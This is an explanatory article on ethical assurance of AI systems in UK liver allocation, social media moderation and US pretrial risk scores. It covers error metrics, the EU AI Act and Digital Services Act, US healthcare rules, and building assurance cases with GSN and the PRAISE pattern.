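# Ethical assurance of AI in medical allocation, content moderation and court decisions

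## What ethical assurance is and how the three kinds of decision differ

Ethical assurance means showing, with arguments and evidence that others can check, that an AI system is ethically acceptable in the setting where it is used. Researchers borrowed the approach from safety engineering, in which the operator of an oil platform, for example, must explain why the platform is safe enough to run. The ethical version is broader and covers whether the system treats people fairly, benefits them, respects their choices and leaves somebody answerable for the result. These questions arise sharply when people use AI to allocate scarce medical care, moderate online posts or inform judges' decisions.

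### Assurance, audit, certification and impact assessment

Assurance means giving others "justified or warranted confidence" that a stated claim about a system is true (Porter, Habli and colleagues, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). The confidence has to be justified because trust can be misplaced. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, since people may rely on a system that does not deserve it or ignore one that does. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) explains that assurance therefore involves both finding out whether a system deserves reliance and conveying the findings to people who cannot run the tests themselves.

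The term "assurance" comes from accounting, where an assurance engagement must have five things, and CDEI applies the same list to AI. The engagement needs three parties (whoever is responsible for the system, a practitioner who examines it and a user who relies on the result), a subject that the practitioner can measure consistently, criteria to measure it against, sufficient evidence, and a conclusion. For example, if a social media company tells a regulator that its model removes few acceptable posts, the company is the responsible party, an outside testing firm could be the practitioner, and the regulator is the user. The criterion would have to be more precise than "few", such as "fewer than five in every hundred removals".

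An audit is narrower than assurance. According to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, auditors look mainly at a system's outcomes, usually after launch, to find fault, whereas assurance also examines the process that produced the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. They treat audit as one large component of assurance. Other researchers use "audit" for everything that Kim and colleagues call assurance, so it is worth checking what any given audit covered.

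In an impact assessment, an organisation tries to anticipate a system's effects on people's rights, equality or the environment. The Canadian government's version, as CDEI described it in 2021, is a questionnaire that departments must complete. It has 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, and it sorts automated decision systems by level of impact. The method suits harms that nobody can yet measure, and it produces a judgement about what might happen. Organisations mostly use these assessments internally.

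Certification is the most formal of these activities. An independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards, so those standards must already exist. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Many standards for AI are still in development, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns that certifying assurance processes now "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". A certificate, an audit report and an impact assessment can all serve as evidence for a claim about a system. Somebody still has to state the claim and explain how the evidence supports it, usually in a structured document called an assurance case.

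### What ethical assurance adds to safety

Burr and Leslie (2021) introduced the term in *Ethical Assurance* for a form of assurance with goals beyond safety. They objected that engineers in earlier work on machine learning tended to consider other values only when they served safety. Engineers would ask for an interpretable model, for instance, because an opaque one might be dangerous to operate. But a defendant whom a judge refuses to release has a claim to understand why, even if the explanation makes nobody safer, and an argument based only on safety leaves out that claim. It leaves out informed consent and respect for autonomy in the same way.

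Porter and colleagues organise the wider set of goals under four principles from medical ethics. Using the system should benefit the people it affects (beneficence), cause them no unjustified harm (non-maleficence), respect their capacity to live by their own reasons (autonomy), and spread benefits and risks equitably among them (justice). Transparency supports all four. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) uses the same scheme for an AI voice agent in healthcare and ranks justice as "first amongst equals".

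Under their test, a use of AI is acceptable if none of the affected groups could reasonably object to it. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) suggests in *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* that this could be a "gold standard". When there are more patients than livers, whoever goes without has something to object to, but the test counts only reasonable objections. A patient could reasonably object if she lost out because the rule undercounted her illness, but not if the rule was fair. People can disagree about which objections are reasonable, so Burr and Leslie want affected people to help settle what a principle such as fairness requires in a particular setting.

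### Three systems

In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) ranks patients for donor livers. It ranks most adults on the waiting list by a score that estimates "transplant benefit", which NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines as expected survival with the liver on offer minus expected survival without a transplant.

The moderation system is a model that a social media platform runs on new posts. It estimates how likely each post is to break a rule, such as a ban on threats, and removes any post above a set likelihood.

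The court example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that many US courts show to judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine factors about the defendant's age, criminal history, current charge and past court attendance. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, published by APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the PSA, the score estimates the likelihood of three outcomes during release: missing court, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime.

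### Counting errors

A few measures recur wherever people test such systems. In the invented example below, a model has screened 1,000 posts, and 100 of them break a rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model leaves it alone | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A *false positive* is a case that the system flagged but should not have, and this example has 90. A *false negative* is a case that the system should have flagged but did not, and there are 20. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in a group that have the property in question, here 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag, here 80 out of 170, or 47%.

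So more than half of the removals are mistakes, even though the model catches 80% of the violations and leaves 90% of the acceptable posts alone. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The model classifies 890 of every 1,000 posts correctly, and a model that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of violations that the model catches and *f* for the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags. Then

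precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 1% of posts break the rule and the model is unchanged, it flags 8 violations and 99 acceptable posts, and precision falls to about 7%. The same arithmetic applies to courts because violent crime during release is rare.

*Calibration* matters for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 30% of the people given a risk of 30% have the outcome. Calibration alone does not make a score useful, because a score that gave everyone the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but a judge could not use it to tell who was riskier.

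All of these measures assume that the right answer is known, but the data often contain only a stand-in for it. The *target* is the quantity that developers build a system to predict or maximise. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in place of the one that matters. One of the PSA's scales is called "new criminal activity", but researchers test it by counting new arrests and charges. Some offences lead to no arrest, and the police arrest some people who have committed no offence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this criticism of COMPAS, another American risk score, and argues that the substitution amplifies racial bias in arrest data. A score can be well calibrated for arrest and still mislead a judge who reads it as a forecast of crime.

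### How the sectors compare

The three systems work at very different scales. NHSBT's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) records 902 liver transplants from deceased donors in the year to March 2026, and 570 patients still waiting when the year ended. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 9,915 offers to named patients over seven and a half years.

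For moderation, the best public figures come from the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for each restriction they impose. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in 180 days, including restrictions on product listings, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Checking each one for a minute would take about 7,000 people working eight hours every day.

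| | Donor livers (UK) | Social media posts | Release before trial (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | About 900 transplants a year | Millions of restrictions a day in the EU | Hundreds of thousands of PSA assessments a year |
| What is scarce | Livers | Reviewers' time | Supervision and support; one defendant's release does not use up another's |
| Who bears a false positive | Patients lower on the list, when the score overrates someone's benefit | The author, and people who would have read the post | A defendant who loses liberty needlessly |
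| Who bears a false negative | The patient whose benefit the score underrates | People whom the post threatens or deceives | Victims of a new offence; the court, if the defendant does not appear |
| Does the truth emerge later? | Half of it, for each patient | Often there is only a judgement to appeal to | Only for defendants whom the judge releases |
| Can anyone undo a wrong decision? | Not after surgery; a patient passed over may live to receive another offer | Yes, though the post may have lost its moment | A judge can end detention but cannot give back the days |
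| Who formally decides | The recipient's surgeon, within NHSBT's rules | The platform | The judge |

### How the differences limit the evidence

In the courts, part of the table of counts stays blank. If a judge detained everyone whom the score flagged, the court would know the total of 170 but never learn how it divides into 80 and 90. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this problem, usually called "selective labels", in which past decisions hide the outcomes that the score is meant to predict. The records can also mislead, because a detained defendant always turns up in court. There are statistical methods for estimating the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) they all rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. Those who test the PSA generally use the outcomes on record.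 *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a validation for the New Mexico courts, left out everyone who stayed in custody throughout the case.

How much this matters is disputed. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) concedes that judges probably detain the more dangerous defendants, so the true base rate of violence may be higher than the rate among those released. But it argues that if the detained are far more dangerous, judges are already identifying them without an algorithm. It adds that if the algorithm does no better than judges where outcomes are visible, there is little reason to trust it where they are not. The argument is good, but it assumes that judges detain people for being dangerous. Some defendants stay in jail because they cannot afford bail, so the size of the gap between the two rates, and perhaps its direction, remains uncertain.

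In content moderation, the post remains available to inspect, but people may still disagree about whether it breaks the rule. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found in *The Gray Area* that moderators disputed one in seven cases across 24 Reddit communities. The two annotators who labelled posts for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shared detailed guidelines and still disagreed, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. A model's measured error rate on such rules therefore depends on who labelled the posts, and some of its "errors" will be cases in which its label matched the other annotator's. To report an error rate honestly, an evaluator has to state whose judgement counted as correct and how often the labellers agreed.

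The volume of decisions helps, since a platform can draw a random sample of any size it likes. It also means that a 1% error rate on those 630 million restrictions would come to 6.3 million mistakes in half a year. Outsiders have less to work with, because the EU database records each restriction but not the post itself, so they can't use it to check whether a removal was right. It also leaves out posts that a platform left up, which is where the false negatives are. Reversals are another source of evidence, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million of them in two years. However, reversals that begin with a complaint provide no evidence about the people who never complained.

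In liver allocation, doctors learn who died waiting and how long recipients survived. They cannot observe the benefit of a transplant, which is the difference between how long a patient would survive with it and without it, because only one of those outcomes happens. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, therefore combines a statistical model of survival on the waiting list with another of survival after transplant. An assurer can test each model against what happened to the patients it describes, but the difference between the two remains an estimate. With about 900 transplants a year, estimates for patients with unusual conditions are based on few cases.

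What testing a model can show also depends on who makes the final decision. When a platform removes a post automatically, the model's output is the decision, so testing the model tests the decision. A surgeon who is offered a liver for a patient has 45 minutes to respond and may decline it. By NHSBT's count, each donor's liver was offered to between one and eighteen named patients, with a median of two. In court, APPR says, the final decision "always lies with the judge", who also hears argument and sees evidence that the score leaves out. Proof that a transplant or court score predicts well therefore doesn't show that patients live longer or that fewer defendants are jailed needlessly. Those outcomes depend on how surgeons and judges use the scores, and they require separate evidence.

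## Finding which laws and official rules apply

The law already requires some of the evidence needed to assure an AI system, so an assurer should identify those requirements early. The assurer first describes how the system is used and finds the statute or regulation that covers that use, then lists the evidence the law requires and the ethical questions it leaves open. The list of open questions is often long. An organisation can comply with every applicable law and still be unable to show that its system treats people fairly.

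A useful description names the organisation that will use the system, the people the system affects, its output and the decision that output informs. Small differences in these details can change which laws apply. Software that scans online posts and flags users for possible extremist views is high-risk under EU law if the police use it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a social media platform uses similar software to remove posts, a different law applies.

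### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI and entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, where that law requires a third party to assess the product. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas. The Commission treats the Annex III list as exhaustive, so a use missing from it does not become high-risk merely because it could do serious harm.

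Three entries in Annex III matter most here. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and emergency patient triage. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Commission's draft gives examples of systems that are and aren't covered.

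| Setting | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public health and care services | Ranking people for limited home-care hours; deciding whether an application for healthcare needs closer examination | Summarising medical reports for a case handler; identifying people who need preventive care, if nobody uses the result to prioritise or exclude them |
| Emergency care | Prioritising patients in an emergency department; spotting life-threatening calls in a queue | Transcribing calls; scheduling appointments; estimating healing time to manage beds |
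| Courts | Drafting judgments; choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Searching case law by keyword; transcribing hearings; assigning cases by workload |

Risk scores for defendants come under a separate entry on law enforcement, point 6(d), even when a criminal court uses them. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Commission reasons that the ban does not cover a score for someone the police already hold on suspicion, because verifiable facts link that person to an offence. Such a score is therefore high-risk but lawful under the Act.

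The European Commission looks at the provider's intended purpose for the system, so having a judge or doctor make the final decision does not change the classification or remove the developer's duties. Who uses the system can also matter, because Point 5(a) applies only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf. It does not cover a private clinic that uses the same software to ration its own appointments.

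### The exemption for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders may qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably does not. Looking up the relevant law for a benefits officer counts as preparation, but recommending what to do with a particular claim does not.

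Profiling rules out the exemption. Profiling is any automated processing of personal data that evaluates someone's health, behaviour, economic situation or similar characteristics. For example, a model that a regional authority uses to rank older people for home-care hours evaluates each person's needs, so its supplier cannot use the exemption. Splitting the model into smaller modules would not change this, because the Commission would assess them together.

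Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Those that claim it must document their reasoning and still register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified these rules but kept them. If a supplier tells a hospital or court that its product is exempt, the buyer should ask to see the documented reasoning.

### What the Act requires as evidence

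The EU AI Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems, and Articles 26 and 27 place duties on deployers.

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 9 | A process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics that the provider chose beforehand |
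| 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, with records of where they came from, what the provider assumes they measure and how it checked them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance |
| 12 | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| 13 | Instructions that tell the deployer about accuracy, limitations and known risks |
| 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and that alerts them to the danger of relying on it too much |
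| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 26 | Competent human overseers, monitoring, logs that the deployer keeps for at least six months, and notice to the people whom the decisions affect |
| 27 | Before first use, an assessment of who could suffer harm to their fundamental rights, how, and what the deployer will do about it |

Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. The 2026 amendment lets them reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

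Article 10 may be the most valuable of these requirements for the home-care model. If the supplier trained the model on the hours people received in the past, it must record the assumption that past hours measure need. An assurer can then challenge that assumption, for example by looking for people who needed help but never applied.

Testing such a model for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to process this data for bias testing when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not require them to run these tests.

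Article 15 of the Act sets no figure for "appropriate" accuracy, so a provider whose model misses one in five people with urgent needs cannot tell from the Act whether that is acceptable. No article requires a comparison with how well staff made the same decisions before, or evidence that people fare better once the system is in use. For every Annex III use except some biometric ones, providers assess their own compliance before launch, so these assessments lack the separate practitioner that an assurance engagement needs.

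### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of the requirements in that table applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both new dates are in Article 1(40) of that regulation, which amends Article 113 of the AI Act.

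Systems that do similar work could have different deadlines. An emergency triage tool that is a medical device and needs a third-party assessment belongs with the regulated products, so its provider appears to have until August 2028. A tool that ranks patients without any clinical assessment may not be a medical device, in which case its provider would have to comply by December 2027.

The European Union explained the delay mainly by a lack of preparation. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo believes the problem lies in the duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she criticises "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and argues that the amendment mostly bought time without fixing either.

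Others object to the delay because it leaves people without protection. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, describes how large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, while some civil society organisations saw the amendment as a retreat from hard-won rights. In the critics' view, a duty that begins in December 2027 does nothing for someone whom a model wrongly ranks low for home care earlier that year.

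The case for waiting is stronger for some duties than for others. Without a standard, a provider can reasonably complain that it does not know how much accuracy is "appropriate". But it does not need a standard to keep logs or write down what its data measure, and a deployer does not need one to tell people that it used a model to help decide their case. The EU could have delayed only the duties that depend on standards and kept the original date for the others.

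The rules for older systems may matter more than the sixteen extra months. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline, the Act's duties will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. The provider may also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This covers the home-care model but not a triage tool sold only to private hospitals. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

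### Content moderation and the Digital Services Act

Annex III does not cover content moderation. The EU regulates it through the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest duties already apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

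The risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate or public security; and harm to public health, children or people's wellbeing, including gender-based violence. A platform must consider how its moderation systems affect each group. It must therefore consider both false negatives, which help illegal content to spread, and false positives, which restrict freedom of expression.

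Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. They might rewrite a rule, review reports of illegal content faster, or test and adjust a model. Other articles require platforms to report error rates, give reasons, handle complaints and pay for independent audits.

The 2026 amendment connects the two laws. The EU's AI Office will supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, and the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits are the starting point for examining those systems. An assurer working on moderation should therefore begin with the platform's latest risk assessment.

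The DSA sets no maximum error rate. It also concerns risks across a whole service, so a platform can describe its overall risk to free expression accurately without establishing whether it was right to remove any particular post. Smaller platforms have no duty under Articles 34 and 35, although their users may lose just as much from a model's mistake.

### Healthcare rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act, so an assurer has to find and combine narrower rules. Three of them directly concern who gets care.

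The broadest rule, part of a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits health organisations that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Under *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), these organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

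These duties have applied since May 2025 and remain in force. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026). The US health department, HHS (2026), announced that the regulation's core protections remain in effect. It is less certain how actively HHS will enforce them. As the compliance date approached, the American College of Radiology noted that changing priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance had made HHS's intentions less clear.

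The duty to identify tools depends on a tool's inputs, so it may not cover a tool that uses none of the listed characteristics but predicts a biased proxy, such as past spending on care. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that tool, but a hospital that searches only for the listed inputs would not find it.

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans with public money for older and disabled people. Since January 2024, federal regulations have required these plans to follow the coverage criteria of traditional Medicare and to consider each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies coverage on medical grounds, a suitably qualified professional must review the decision. The federal agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that plans may use algorithms to help make coverage decisions, but a prediction of how long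 someone will need nursing care cannot by itself justify ending that care. The agency later proposed specific safeguards for AI but declined to adopt them in April 2025, so the general rules still apply to plans that use AI.

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has applied to health plans and insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. The tool must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must review the tool's performance periodically and let the state inspect it.

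SB 1120 does not protect every Californian. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and state insurance law generally does not cover employers that pay for their workers' care directly. Neither SB 1120 nor the Medicare rules limit how often an insurer may be wrong. Both require a professional to take part in a denial, but a professional's signature does not show that they considered the case independently.

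### Scores that fall outside the definition of AI

A system can be classified under the AI Act only if it is an "AI system", which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Many influential scores are close to this boundary.

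One example is MELD, a formula that estimates how likely a patient with liver disease is to die soon. It combines a few blood test results using fixed weights. Since 2006, Germany has used versions of MELD to rank most patients waiting for a liver. Researchers derived the weights from data on past patients, which resembles machine learning, but a doctor can calculate the score by hand and the formula is the same for every patient.

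The European Commission's examples do not include organ allocation, but a footnote discusses a similar case, tools that match voters with parties. The Commission would not regard such a tool as an AI system if it used only "static questionnaires with fixed scoring". By that reasoning, MELD would probably fall outside the Act. So would a court score like the PSA, which also uses fixed points, if a European court adopted it. A machine-learning model that ranked liver patients in the same order as MELD would probably be an AI system and, if a public authority used it, high-risk.

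There is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently. The European Union explains the high-risk requirements as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks and a lack of transparency. A fixed formula is predictable and anyone can inspect it, but it can still be biased. The original MELD was public throughout its use, yet it tended to underestimate the risk to women, who waited longer than their illness justified. It did so partly because it used creatinine, a substance in the blood that is usually lower in women than in men with the same kidney function. In 2023 the US transplant system adopted a new version that adds points for female patients.

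The American non-discrimination rule avoids this problem by defining tools according to their use. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the rule also covers non-automated tools, such as a triage flowchart. The current American version of MELD uses sex as an input, so a transplant hospital that relies on it for clinical decisions appears to have a duty to identify the tool and consider the risk of discrimination. That need not mean removing the variable, which in this case reduces a bias.

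Other European laws still apply to simple scores. Data protection law covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI, and equality law applies to the decision itself. But if a transplant body's formula falls outside the AI Act, the Act does not require the body to record what the data measure, test the formula against chosen metrics or monitor it in use. The body can still adopt Articles 9 to 15 as a checklist. Its assurance case should then state that this is voluntary, because no regulator will check compliance.

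## Writing the assurance case and testing its argument

The law leaves many ethical questions open, so an organisation needs an assurance case to explain why it thinks a system is acceptable. The case starts with one main claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims and connects each one to evidence.

For example, suppose the regional authority has 200 places in its programme of daily visits and 1,000 applicants, and wants its home-care model to rank the applicants by need.

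### The parts of an assurance case

The authority's *top claim* might be that using the model to help fill the 200 places is ethically acceptable. The *context* specifies what that claim covers, including the version of the model, the people it ranks and the meaning of "acceptable". The *strategy* is how the author divides the claim, for instance by arguing separately about benefits, harms, choice and fairness. The author then either divides each *sub-claim* further or supports it with *evidence*, such as a test report or interviews with applicants.

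Context matters because evidence about one use may not support another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, recommends also stating which changes would require reassessing the claim. If the authority retrained the model or opened the programme to younger disabled people, its existing evidence might no longer apply.

Authors often draw the case as a diagram. The most widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

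| Element | Shape in GSN | Home-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Few people with urgent needs miss out on a place |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about benefits, harms, choice and fairness |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The definition of an urgent need |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | A report on nurses' visits to people with low ranks |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished, which helps a reviewer find the gaps.

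A good case also records defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds that GSN can represent. A rebutting defeater is a supported argument that the claim is wrong. For example, nurses might visit people whom the model ranked low and find many of them in urgent need. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim. For example, the nurses might find few urgent needs but have known each person's rank before the visit. The claim may still be true, but the visits give little reason to believe it.

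### From safety cases to ethical assurance

Major accidents helped spread the method. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally, as Porter and colleagues recount. GSN's designers drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue in practice and used the word *warrant* for the reason that connects evidence to a claim. For example, a knock at the door is good evidence that a friend has arrived only if she was due at about that time.

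Burr and Leslie apply this structure to ethical goals, and illustrate their steps with an imaginary tool that helps hospital staff prioritise patients:

1. The team states a goal that names the system, the setting and the ethical aim, such as greater health equity.
2. It identifies what must be true of the tool and of the project to achieve that goal. One requirement might be that experts have checked the data for patients who had poor access to diagnosis.
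3. It collects evidence that each of these things is true.
4. It writes down the warrants, which forces it to reveal its assumptions.

The team repeats this cycle, which Burr and Leslie call "reflect, act, justify", from the planning of the tool until its retirement.

Affected people play their most important role in the warrants. Suppose the team adjusts the tool to satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness. Tests can show that the adjustment worked, but not that the team picked the right definition. Burr and Leslie suggest supporting that choice with the warrant that a representative group of affected people and experts selected the definition after deliberating together. It is sensible to use testing for the adjustment and deliberation for the choice of definition, but the warrant fails if the group left out the patients whom the definition disadvantages.

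Affected people can also question the choice of proxy at the start and challenge the finished case, which Burr and Leslie treat as a "living document". Burr and Leslie use fewer symbols than GSN to make this easier. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies an open-source platform to a simulation of UK airspace. Cases on that platform also consist of a short list of elements.

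### The PRAISE pattern

PRAISE, the template by Porter and colleagues, covers a system's overall ethical acceptability. Its top claim is about the system's use, because people can misuse a well-designed system and cannot acceptably use one that was developed unethically. The claim directly beneath it, about justice, is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. Three further arguments support the justice claim.

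In the argument about benefits, the team lists every group that stands to gain, including the developer and the operator. It records what each group gains, how likely the gain is, how much it matters to them and how the team will monitor it. A hoped-for benefit cannot offset a real risk, so if the home-care supplier expects fewer hospital admissions but has no data, the authority should not count them in the model's favour.

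The argument about harm follows the same steps for injury, distress, loss of privacy, discrimination and financial loss. It can hold even when some risk remains, just as a surgeon may justifiably expose a patient to some danger for the patient's own good.

The argument about autonomy has five parts and covers the people in closest contact with the system. The system should not unduly nudge or coerce them, and it should not deceive them. It should respond to features of the situation that they would consider relevant. They should be able to give or refuse informed consent, and someone should be able to stop the system when it goes wrong. Where individual consent is not feasible, Porter and colleagues would accept consent from a trustworthy regulator.

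The supporting principle, transparency, requires the team to disclose how the system works and why people made the decisions that shaped it. The information should be truthful, relevant, clear and sufficient, but not excessive, because a developer can hide a problem in a mass of documents.

PRAISE does not explain how to test the model itself. *The BIG Argument*, from the University of York, therefore combines it with two technical methods, one for autonomous systems in complex environments and one for machine learning. In the home-care case, the technical argument would cover matters such as the quality of the training data, and PRAISE would cover how the ranking affects people.

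### Weighing benefits and risks across groups

Each of the three arguments produces a table, or matrix, of the benefits, risks or constraints for each group. The team then reviews the tables together in three stages.

The team first looks for unacceptable combinations of risk, benefit and limits on autonomy. No group should bear only risk, a group that bears risk for minimal benefit should receive compensation, and nobody at risk should also have their autonomy unduly limited. If the team cannot remove such a combination, it should not deploy the system.

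The result depends heavily on how the team defines the groups. If all home-care applicants form one group, the model passes easily, because 200 of them receive care. If the people below the cut-off form a group, the model fails, but so would any other way of sharing out 200 places, including a lottery. The test is more informative with groups that exist before anyone ranks the applicants, such as people who live alone or have dementia.

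The next stage is to check whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues imagine a robot taxi service that suits most passengers but is hard for disabled people to use. The service would benefit the average passenger but widen the gap between disabled people and other passengers.

Finally, specialists and affected people, or their trusted representatives, discuss the whole distribution. They move back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and propose changes until everyone can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of such reasoning "reflective equilibrium". Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but Porter and colleagues doubt that participants could do this. They instead ask participants to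 seek a conclusion they could justify to everyone else. An independent person, such as an ethicist, is present to stop powerful groups from dominating.

The process has no formula for deciding how much distress outweighs a shorter wait, because the two have no common unit. PRAISE shows who benefits and who is worse off, but people still have to decide whether the trade-off is fair.

### What the Dora trial found

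In *Ethics in conversation*, three York researchers and three employees of Ufonia applied PRAISE to Dora, the company's AI system. Dora telephones patients, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it by 2023.

The team already had evidence of some benefits. In a study of patients recovering from cataract surgery, an eye doctor judged which patients needed attention without seeing Dora's answers. Dora flagged 94% of those patients and cleared 86% of the others. In routine use, 742 of 1,015 patients completed the call, and 60% of them needed no appointment with a clinician. The 60% figure leaves out the 273 people who did not complete a call, some of whom may have been too ill or confused to do so.

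Four workshops revealed problems that such figures don't capture, many of which concerned clinicians. Dora could free staff from repetitive calls, but trainees might lose the practice those calls provide. If Dora handles the easy patients, clinicians might see only difficult ones and burn out sooner. The law was also unclear about who would be liable if a clinician wrongly followed or rejected Dora's advice.

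Individual clinicians also had little say, since their employers decided whether to use Dora. The team worried that clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had not chosen and could barely control.

Some patients might also lose out, including those who speak little English, have complex needs or dislike phone calls. They could still benefit indirectly if Dora freed appointments for them. The team suggested offering every patient a call from a person, giving them a number to call with concerns, and clarifying who is responsible for what. It also suggested that hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff.

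The team found no clearly unacceptable combination of risks and benefits, but this finding assumed that the limits on autonomy were not "undue". The team had left open whether they were, after observing that patients and clinicians in the NHS already have limited choice. That observation is a weak defence, because an existing restriction does not justify adding another.

The results were interim, and patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators had not yet taken part. Half the authors worked for Ufonia, which is a reason to be cautious about the favourable findings. Their employment also makes the findings about clinicians more credible, since the company had little to gain from publishing them.

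### A case for 200 home-care places

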